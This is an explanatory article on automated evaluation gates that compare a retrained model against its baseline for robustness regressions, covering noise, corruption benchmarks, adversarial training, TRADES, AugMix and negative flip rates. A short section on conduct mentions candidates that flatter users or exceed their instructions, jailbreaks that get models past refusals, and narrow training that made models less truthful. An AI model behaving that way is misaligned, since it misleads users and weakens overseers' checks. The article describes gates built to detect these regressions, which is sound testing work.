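# Automated evaluation gates for detecting robustness regressions in newly trained models

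## What an evaluation gate is and how a better model can be less robust

An evaluation gate is a set of automated tests, with a decision rule, that a newly trained machine-learning model must pass before its developer uses or releases it. Such tests matter because nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line. The behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones using a formula called the training objective, and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the difference. Further training can therefore change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

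A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) describes a sweep of training runs that leaves hundreds of checkpoints, from which reviewers must choose for release. To compare them, the reviewers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or pictures with known answers and a way of scoring. The test items must stay out of the training data, since a model can do well on items it has already seen and badly on new ones. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, distinguishes evaluation, which measures a model on a held-out test set, from validation, which confirms that the model does better than some baseline. A gate automates validation by comparing the newly trained model, called the candidate, with an earlier model that serves as the baseline, usually the one in service.

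### The steps of a gate

The developer first freezes the candidate's parameters, instructions and settings until the tests end. The developer should also write down the rule for passing before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, people can accept a regression in a release they favour and fail another release for the same regression.

The candidate and the baseline then both run on two versions of the same test inputs. The clean inputs are the originals. The perturbed inputs are the same items after a perturbation, a change that should not alter the right answer, such as a typing error in a question or noise in a photograph. Both models should get identical noisy photographs, so that differences in the noise don't affect the comparison. Identical inputs also allow a paired comparison, item by item, which identifies the negative flips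 (inputs that the baseline got right and the candidate gets wrong). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping the baseline runnable and rerunning at least a sample of it, even though reusing its old scores would save computing time, because a score can change when the scoring program changes and the model does not.

A candidate may also fail a comparison because of how it was put together, rather than because of a fault in what it learned. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that detect attacks in network traffic and that engineers retrain as the traffic changes. Replacing the old model looked harmful on average when the retrained model had to take its inputs through the old model's preprocessing, but that average harm did not persist once each model had its own preprocessing. Giving the new model 2,000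 training examples per class instead of 512 improved the result of replacement on all three benchmarks, by between 0.38 and 1.67 points of accuracy averaged over the classes. When the researchers replayed thirteen stretches of real traffic in time order, always installing the new model never did worse than never updating, so a gate does not always have a harmful update to catch.

A common gate rule combines a minimum score with a limit on how far the score may fall below the baseline. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* documents a working gate for Google's machine-learning software. Its sample configuration requires an accuracy of at least 0.5 and forbids a fall of more than one ten-billionth from the baseline, which in practice means any fall. The gate marks a candidate that meets both conditions as "blessed", and the next program in the chain may then put it into service.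 On the first run there is no baseline, so only the minimum applies.

Other gates allow a score to fall by up to a set amount, called the tolerance. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for updates to a four-billion-parameter language model. The candidate must pass four checks, each on material absent from its training. Accuracy on the test sets of every earlier release may drop by at most 0.05, and accuracy on a frozen suite of general tasks by at most 0.02. A check that nobody ran counts as a fail, which prevents a candidate from passing because its perturbed tests crashed.

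An average over all test items can mislead even when the rule is strict. In an example from Google Cloud, a new version of a model that predicts which customers will leave a company may be more accurate overall but vary widely in accuracy from region to region. Developers can therefore apply the thresholds to each segment of the data separately, as TensorFlow's gate does for every segment the developer defines.

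A candidate that passes goes forward. If it fails, *CLAP* (2026), a design for controlling releases of specialised language-model agents, allows the developer to hold it, give it a limited trial, reject it, or repair it with more or different training. A repaired model is a new candidate and must go through the whole sequence again, because the earlier passes apply to the model as it was before the repair. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, wants organisations to decide in advance which results block a release, which call for further review and which start an incident response, and warns that good tests may otherwise have no influence on practice. Pollanen notes that a gate can clear a bad model or turn away a good one. In case a bad model gets through, the system in *The Frontier Must Grow* includes a rollback command that restores the release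 from which the current one was trained.

### Three models and two scores

A model's clean score is its performance on the original inputs, and its perturbed score is its performance on the same inputs after perturbation. Its robustness gap is the clean score minus the perturbed score. A robustness regression occurs when the candidate's perturbed score is lower than the baseline's. An invented example with one baseline and two candidates shows why these terms need to be kept separate.

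| Model | Clean score | Perturbed score | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Candidate B | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| Candidate C | 86% | 78% | 8 points |

Candidate B scores six points higher than the model it would replace on ordinary benchmarks, so a gate based only on clean scores passes it. On perturbed inputs, B scores four points lower, which is a robustness regression. A rule based on perturbed scores stops B only if the tolerance is smaller than that drop, so a tolerance of 0.02 would block it but 0.05 would not.

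Whether it is right to stop B depends on how many of the inputs it receives in service will be perturbed. If that share is q, B gains 6 points on the remaining 1 − q and loses 4 points on q, so it beats the baseline on average when 6(1 − q) > 4q, that is, when fewer than 60% of inputs are perturbed. A developer who is confident that nine in ten inputs will be clean could reasonably accept B. The argument for accepting it is weaker if the developer does not know q, or if mistakes on perturbed inputs do more harm than mistakes on clean ones (a blurred scan may come from the sickest patient), and it fails if someone else can choose the inputs.

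Candidate C scores 86% on clean inputs and 78% on perturbed ones, which is 6 and 4 points higher than the baseline. The gap between the two scores has widened from 6 points to 8, but only because the clean score rose more than the perturbed score. C has no robustness regression, because it handles perturbed inputs better than the baseline does.

The two measures are easy to confuse because the usual definitions of robustness concern a single model. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) define a system as robust to a kind of small perturbation if it performs similarly with and without the perturbation. By that standard, C is slightly less robust than the baseline. But a gate that used only this gap in performance would work badly, because it would stop C and pass a candidate that scored 70% on both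 tests, which is worse than the baseline on each. The gap is still worth reporting. Perturbation raises the baseline's error rate from 20% to 26%, an increase of less than a third, and C's from 14% to 22%, an increase of more than half, so anyone who predicts C's performance in service from its clean score will be further off than with the baseline.

### Noise, natural shifts and adversaries

A score on perturbed inputs means little unless the developer specifies the perturbation. Tamponi and colleagues separate "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should hold steady, from "robustness to what", the changes it should withstand. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* distinguishes eight concepts of robustness, some of which concern problems that arise well before anyone tests a finished model, such as wrong labels in the training data. For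 a gate, the differences between random noise, natural shifts and adversarial inputs matter most.

Random noise is the simplest perturbation to produce. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise ε to each numerical input of a trained network, without changing the network itself. The perturbed error is the average of (y − NN(x + ε))² over the test items, where x is the input, y is the right answer and NN(x + ε) is the network's output for the noisy input. When ε is zero, this is the clean error. They draw the noise many times and record the error that the network stays under in 95% of draws. They measure the noise relative to the natural spread of each input. On their fitted curves, a network that reads handwritten digits reached twice its clean error when the noise was about 15% of that spread,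 with every pixel affected. A network for breast-cancer diagnosis reached twice its clean error at about 30%, and one for heart disease had not quite doubled its error when the noise equalled the spread. A gate that used the same noise level for every model would therefore test some models much more severely than others.

A natural shift is an unintended difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a detector for lymphoma in dogs, trained on cell samples from a referral centre and meant for rural practices. The rural practices have different cameras and staff, and a different share of their dogs have the disease. The change in share goes beyond perturbation in the strict sense, because it alters the mix of cases and not just their appearance. A developer cannot reproduce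 it by altering the old test images and needs new data from the place of use.

Finally, an adversary picks the change that does the most damage. Such a change can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when it is too small for a person to see. The score on adversarial inputs therefore estimates a model's worst-case performance, while noise tests usually measure its average performance. The average can improve while the worst case deteriorates. Not every developer needs to protect a model against attack. Tamponi and colleagues write that this protection is crucial for a self-driving car but may not be relevant for an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads.

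### Why a gain on one score can cost another

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the training objective, so a property that the objective leaves out can improve or worsen. Suppose that fine texture helps to tell two animals apart in clean photographs. A model that relies on texture scores higher on the clean test but loses accuracy when blur removes the texture, while a model that relies on outline might score a little lower on the clean test but stay accurate under blur. If the training photographs are all sharp, the objective favours texture. (Researchers have also derived formal trade-offs between accuracy and robustness under particular assumptions.) In other cases, the objective may not favour either kind of model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models equally good on ordinary held-out data can differ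 on stress tests because of choices as arbitrary as the random seed used in training, and concludes that developers must test required behaviour explicitly.

Longer training can have the same effect. In an experiment in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on clean test pictures kept rising until training converged, while accuracy under noise peaked at an earlier checkpoint and then slowly declined. The noise was inside the network and not in the pictures, so the result does not carry over directly to blurred photographs or misspelt questions. But it shows how a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy can miss a more robust one from the same run.

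*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports real models that behaved like candidates B and C. Its experiments trained image classifiers on a mixture of clean and adversarially altered pictures. Doubling the relative weight of the clean pictures made a network called WideResNet behave like B on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, while its accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. A smaller network, ResNet18, behaved like C under a medium attack. Its clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77% and its attacked accuracy from 66.69% to 66.83%, widening the gap between them by about half a point. Under the strongest attack, its gap narrowed. These differences are small, and a second training run might reverse some of them.

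Better models are often more robust too, so robustness regressions are not the normal result of progress. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared 13 image models and found that their order by clean accuracy was nearly the same as their order on corrupted pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the same order. With 13 models, though, that correlation still allows one or two pairs of neighbours to swap places, and a candidate and its baseline are often neighbours. According to the underspecification study, enforcing the wanted behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy, which is some reason to repair a model like B instead of discarding it.

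### The same comparison applied to conduct

Developers also use gates to compare how models behave. A behavioural regression occurs when a candidate behaves worse than its baseline on a tested trait, such as honesty or keeping to the task, regardless of its accuracy. For instance, a candidate may answer more clean inputs correctly than its baseline but more readily flatter the user or exceed its instructions. A test with perturbed inputs may not reveal this, and a steady score on such a test is no evidence against a behavioural regression.

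The steps stay the same. Zhou proposes rerunning a frozen test suite whenever the underlying model changes, partly to detect weakened refusals. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, and regression tests that use jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) from earlier testing periods. The company also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreak tests belong to both families because they measure conduct under inputs that an adversary has chosen.

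A model's behavior can get worse while the skill it is trained on improves, much as B's perturbed score fell while its clean score rose. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were trained on a narrow task. In 13 combinations of model and random seed, the model became significantly less truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Seven got worse on a broader alignment benchmark. Truthfulness tended to fall in step with improvement on the task, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the harm by stopping training just before it begins.

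*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) provides direct evidence that an automated gate catches bad conduct. Researchers removed key safety constraints from the prompts of a system that handles support tickets, then compared it with the latest baseline on 60 samples from each of two datasets. The policy compliance rate fell by 0.97 and 0.93, and the gate rejected the altered system on both. Faults this large are easy to detect, and they came from altered prompts, not from training. The gate also rejected a subtler variant that skewed ticket routing, with policy compliance on one dataset down by only 0.02, or about one ticket in 60. A gate this sensitive will probably stop some candidates that are no worse than the model they would replace.

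## Image classifiers tested on noisy and blurred pictures

Many of the tests and repairs that robustness gates use come from research on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Pictures are convenient for testing robustness because a computer can add noise or blur to thousands of them, at any strength, without changing the right answers. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021, and the classifiers in it are now old, but its measures and training methods are still in use. Its main disagreement, over whether a more accurate classifier has to be less robust, also continues.

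### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C out of the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
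- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Developers should not train on these corruptions, because a classifier can memorise one kind of damage and still fail on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning a model before the test.

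Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does), so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. The benchmark corrects for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [sum of E(s, c) over the five severities] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet].

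The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average, over the 15 corruptions, of a classifier's error divided by AlexNet's, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. A candidate whose mCE is higher than its baseline's has a robustness regression. The relative mCE measures the robustness gap by subtracting each classifier's clean error from its corrupted errors before the division.

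| Classifier | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 resembles candidate C in the first section's invented example. Multiplying the ratios by AlexNet's errors gives an average error on corrupted pictures of about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 does much better on corrupted pictures, but its error on clean pictures fell by slightly more, so the gap between clean and corrupted error grew from about 35 points to 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the gains on corrupted pictures came mostly from higher general accuracy, and that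 robustness itself had barely changed. The DenseNet and ResNeXt designs narrowed the gap, and larger versions narrowed it further.

Some pairs in the table follow the same pattern as candidate B. SqueezeNet makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but more on corrupted ones. Replacing ResNet-18 with VGG-19 would cut the clean error by 2.6 points but raise the mCE by 4.2. A gate based on clean scores would also wrongly stop a developer from replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, which is 1.7 points worse on clean pictures but better on corrupted ones.

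### A case where accuracy must cost robustness

Early evidence on adversarial robustness was less encouraging. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to fail under smaller adversarial changes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues offered an explanation by constructing an artificial classification task where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

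Each item in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The item has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, for some small η. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives only 95% accuracy, so a classifier has to rely on the weak features to reach 99%.

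An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together the weak features indicate the wrong label. This change is tiny compared with the natural spread of the weak features and much too small to flip the strong one.

The bound follows from a count of errors. Consider an attacked item whose strong feature is right. Its weak features now point the wrong way, so it looks exactly like an ordinary item of the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Ordinary items with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on 1% of all items, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked items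 whose strong feature is right. Those are 95% of attacked items, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. (If it makes its errors on other items instead, it gains even less under attack.)

Any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19% when standard accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when it is 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has standard and robust accuracy of 95%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between standard and robust accuracy is part of the task itself.

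Tsipras and colleagues also used real pictures to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean, or unaltered, pictures. At every step, this method finds the small change to each training picture that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed version. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness scale, an ordinary network scored 92.20% on clean pictures and 0.00% under attack, while an adversarially trained one scored 79.57% and 41.93%. When half of each training batch was clean, the clean score rose to 84.72% but the attacked score fell to 37.56%. However, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, especially on handwritten digits.

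### The reply, and what happens under natural shifts

The theorem applies to real pictures only if they resemble the artificial task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures do not. For four picture datasets, they measured how far each test picture lies from the nearest training picture of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.220, about seven times the 0.031 by which attackers in these experiments can usually change each pixel value. The researchers excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures from two of the datasets.

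If every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier can label every picture correctly, even after the picture is moved by less than r. This classifier divides the picture's distance from the nearest member of each class by r and chooses the class with the smallest result. An unaltered picture scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap because its classes follow bell curves, which overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the pictures.

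The proof is sound but of little practical use to a developer, because its classifier needs access to every possible picture of each class, and a program with that access would not need training. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that networks might rely on fragile features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, no robust network came close to the 93.81% clean accuracy of ordinary training. Adversarial training reached 99.84% on the training pictures but only 83.51% on new ones, which suggests that these methods fit their training pictures too closely. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy under attack by nearly four points with no loss of clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20%, while accuracy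 under attack fell from 43.51% to 43.07%.

So the trade-off may not be inevitable, but developers should expect it. The WideResNet in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, described in the first section, still showed it in 2026.

The results above concern adversaries, but when nobody chooses the change to do harm, more accurate classifiers usually do better. ImageNet-C is partial evidence of this, though its corruptions are computer-made. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ran a test with ordinary photographs. They took trained ImageNet classifiers, retrained the last layer to recognise 25 broad types such as birds and bears, and tested them on subtypes absent from training, such as an unfamiliar species of bird. The new subtypes were noticeably harder to classify, but accuracy on them rose with ImageNet accuracy along a single trend line, and no design departed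 far from it. The 2026 comparison of 13 image models described in the first section fits this pattern. A developer can reasonably expect a more accurate classifier to cope better with a new camera or a foggy day, but not with attacks.

### Training with noise as a form of regularisation

When a gate rejects a candidate for a robustness regression, developers usually retrain it with regularisation, a term or constraint that favours steadier or simpler solutions over the closest fit to the training objective. The simplest way to regularise is to add random noise to the training inputs, whereas Levene and Harris add it only to the test inputs. Developers can also average the parameters of the old and new models. They regularise language models in similar ways.

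For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·x. Its loss on an item with right answer y is (y − w·x)². Now add to the inputs a noise vector ε, whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance σ². The loss becomes

(y − w·x − w·ε)² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ε) + (w·ε)².

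Average this over the noise. The middle term vanishes because ε averages to zero. In the last term the cross-products between different entries also average to zero, and each squared entry averages to σ². This leaves

expected loss = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights. Suppose two inputs always carry the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) fit the clean data equally well, but the penalty is σ² for the first pair and σ²/2 for the second, so noise favours the model that spreads its reliance over both inputs.

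Christopher Bishop extended the result to neural networks in 1995. A network's output f(x) is not linear, but for small noise it is nearly so: f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·ε. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input changes, and it takes the place of w. The same algebra then gives

expected loss ≈ (y − f(x))² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖².

The exact expansion has one more term of order σ², which multiplies the error y − f(x) by the curvature of f. This term averages to zero once the network's output matches the average correct answer for each input, because positive and negative errors then cancel. Noise therefore trains the network to have small gradients, so its output changes little when the input changes slightly.

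This protects against random noise much better than against an adversary, and the artificial task shows why. A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features gives each a weight of 1/10,000, so ‖w‖² is only 0.0001 and the noise penalty has little effect on it. Random changes to so many features mostly cancel out, but an adversary pushes them all in the same harmful direction. This moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 however many features there are. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear model on this task penalizes exactly this sum and drives the weak features' weights to zero.

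Real networks behave similarly. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to give steady outputs under Gaussian noise. It scored 94.64% on clean pictures and 0.15% under attack. A network trained with a gradient penalty scored 95.34% and 0%. Yang and colleagues got 21.32% under attack with a gradient penalty, but only 80.74% on clean pictures, so the results depend heavily on the form and strength of the penalty.

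Training on noisy pictures can fail to make a classifier more robust, even to ordinary corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich retrained ResNet-50 for five epochs (passes through the training data) so that its outputs on pictures with uniform noise would match those on the clean originals. They tried several noise levels and penalty weights, and every combination raised the mean corruption error (mCE). The retrained models did no better even on the benchmark's other kinds of noise.

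### TRADES and the price of resisting attack

Zhang and colleagues proposed a stronger regulariser called TRADES. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the original picture wrong, or it gets the original right but so narrowly that a permitted change tips it into another class. The share of pictures in the second group, which they call the boundary error, is exactly the robustness gap under attack. TRADES penalises the two kinds of failure separately, by minimising the average over training pictures of

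L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here L measures how far apart its two arguments are, and the maximum runs over all pictures x′ within the permitted distance of x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises differences between the model's outputs for x and nearby pictures, regardless of the correct answer. β sets the weight of steadiness relative to clean accuracy (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ).

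The maximum has no simple formula, so the computer searches for it before adjusting the network's parameters. It starts from the picture plus a very small random change, then takes ten steps in the direction that most alters the output, pulling the picture back within the permitted distance after each step. This search typically makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

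The second term compares two outputs and doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES that does this, using an ordinary classifier's outputs in place of the missing labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β. Five of them show the pattern.

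| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. On a larger network, WideResNet, ordinary training gave 95.29% clean accuracy, while TRADES with β = 6 gave 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under attack.

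The TRADES network loses ten points of clean accuracy. If the ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, as Yang and colleagues found with theirs, the TRADES network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 15% of incoming pictures are adversarial. Few services receive close to that share. Yang and colleagues concede that a self-driving car will rarely meet an adversarial street sign, and that a designer facing this trade-off might choose the ordinary network. TRADES may still be the better choice if one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. A developer who chooses it also has to change the gate, because a ten-point loss on clean pictures will exceed any ordinary tolerance for a drop in the clean score.

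### AugMix's consistency loss

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes a repair for noise, blur and weather that takes less computation. It also trains the network on altered pictures, but varies the alterations so much that the network cannot memorise them. The computer makes three altered copies of a picture, each through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. It averages the copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original so that the picture stays fairly close to a real one. The procedure leaves out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness, and uses no noise or blur.

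The computer does this twice for each training picture and compares the network's outputs on the original and the two mixed versions. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per category. Call the three lists p₁, p₂ and p₃ and their average M. The training loss is

L(p₁, y) + λ · ⅓ [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The bracketed expression multiplied by one third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It works as a consistency loss because it is zero only when all three outputs agree.

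A small example shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose there are two categories, and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the original picture and one mixed version, but only 0.3 on the other mixed version. The average M is then 0.7 for the right category and 0.3 for the wrong one, and the divergence is about 0.19. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which reused this loss on other kinds of network, gives AugMix's value of λ as 12, so the penalty is about 2.3. The classification loss on the original picture is only about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network almost entirely towards making its answer on the 0.3 version agree with the others.

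On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, the error fell from 55.6% to 38.3%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images did not fall. The error fell for every corruption at every severity, although the networks had trained on none of them, which is good evidence that they had not merely memorised the corruptions.

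In the same experiments, Cutout, which covers part of each training picture, raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 30.2%, even though it can improve accuracy on clean pictures. A developer who added it to a training recipe and tested only on clean pictures could easily miss the robustness regression.

AugMix is still in use. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes it alongside a simpler method that adds one contrast-shifted copy of each picture to the training loss.

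### Failures under perturbations that the gate does not test

One method of improving robustness cannot replace another. Adversarial training greatly raises accuracy under attack, but in the AugMix experiments it lowered the average error on the ordinary corruptions in CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%. A gate that tested only adversarial changes would pass such a network as robust even though it would still do badly on foggy images.

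The choice of attack can change which of two models looks more robust. Zhang and colleagues compared WideResNets trained with β = 1 and β = 6. Under their main attack, the β = 6 network scored higher, 56.61% to 49.14%. Under another attack, C&W, it scored lower, 81.24% to 84.03%. If the β = 1 network were the baseline and the β = 6 network the candidate, a gate using the main attack would report a large improvement, while a gate using C&W would report a robustness regression.

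*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an automated system that attacks a classifier under several limits on how much the pixels may change, and also tests it with spatial changes such as rotation and semantic ones such as a shift in colour. The system reports worst-case as well as average robustness. On leading models from a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below average robustness. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. It found that average robustness had improved, but that in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

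An average over perturbations can hide a failure, as an average over regions can. On ImageNet-C, VGG-11 has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than AlexNet, 93.5 against 100, but makes 7% more errors on pixelated pictures. A separate tolerance for each perturbation would catch this, but running more tests also makes it more likely that one fails by chance.

Even a test of the right kind can give a false pass if the attack is weak. Most attacks use the network's gradients to find a harmful change to the input, and some training methods make those gradients misleading without making the network safer, a problem called gradient masking. According to Talluri, a re-examination of more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks lowered their robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Talluri reports that TRADES can also mask gradients at some settings of β,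 batch size and learning rate, a problem examined in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024). A developer who retrains a failed candidate with TRADES should therefore rerun the gate with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

Running strong attacks with many kinds of perturbation takes a lot of computing, so AUTO-ART screens models first. One check looks for signs of gradient masking. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have the problem, but this figure doesn't show how many it missed. Another check scores a model by how well its internal features separate the classes, and is about 30 times faster than an attack. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with those of the full attack, so the two could disagree on the order of nearly one pair of models in ten. These are one researcher's results for his own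 system. If they hold, they support using the fast score to decide which candidates get the full attack first, but not to decide whether to release a model.

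## Updated models that fail on inputs the old version got right

A gate that compares average scores can pass a new model without showing how many items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model answers 8,000 of 10,000 test items correctly and the new model answers 8,300. The new model may have corrected 300 wrong answers and introduced no new errors, or it may have corrected 800 and introduced 500, leaving anyone who relied on those 500 answers worse off.

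The negative flip rate (NFR) measures such losses. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it as

NFR = (items that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) ÷ (all items).

With 500 losses, the negative flip rate (NFR) is 5%. The positive flip rate, the share of items won, is then 8%, and the difference between the two rates is always the change in accuracy, here 3 points. The two accuracies alone only narrow the NFR to between 0% and 17%, because anywhere from none to all of the new model's 1,700 errors could be on items that the old model got right. Finding the actual NFR requires comparing the two models' results item by item. Published rates are not always comparable, because some researchers divide by only the items that the old model got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and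 Lu, 2026) does this, which would turn the 5% into 6.25%.

It may seem odd to worry about 500 losses that come with 800 wins. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, reply that people learn when they can trust a system. Drivers learn where an autopilot is safe to use, and the owner of a large photo collection learns which searches work. A new failure in a familiar place may therefore cost more than an unexpected success is worth. If it costs c times as much, the update in the example is worth making only when 800 > 500c, that is, when c is below 1.6. (The developer also needs a significance test, to check that 800 against 500 is more than chance.)

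### Flips between two copies of the same network

Negative flips occur even when the new model is no better or worse overall than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. Both had an accuracy of 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Yan and colleagues count half of these, 5.2%, as negative flips, because equal accuracy means that wins and losses balance. Replacing one model with the other would gain nothing on average and would break about one right answer in 15. Even a large improvement, such as replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152, has a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 3%.

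Starting both models from the same pretrained network does not prevent flips either. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, two classifiers that started this way had an NFR of 7.8%.

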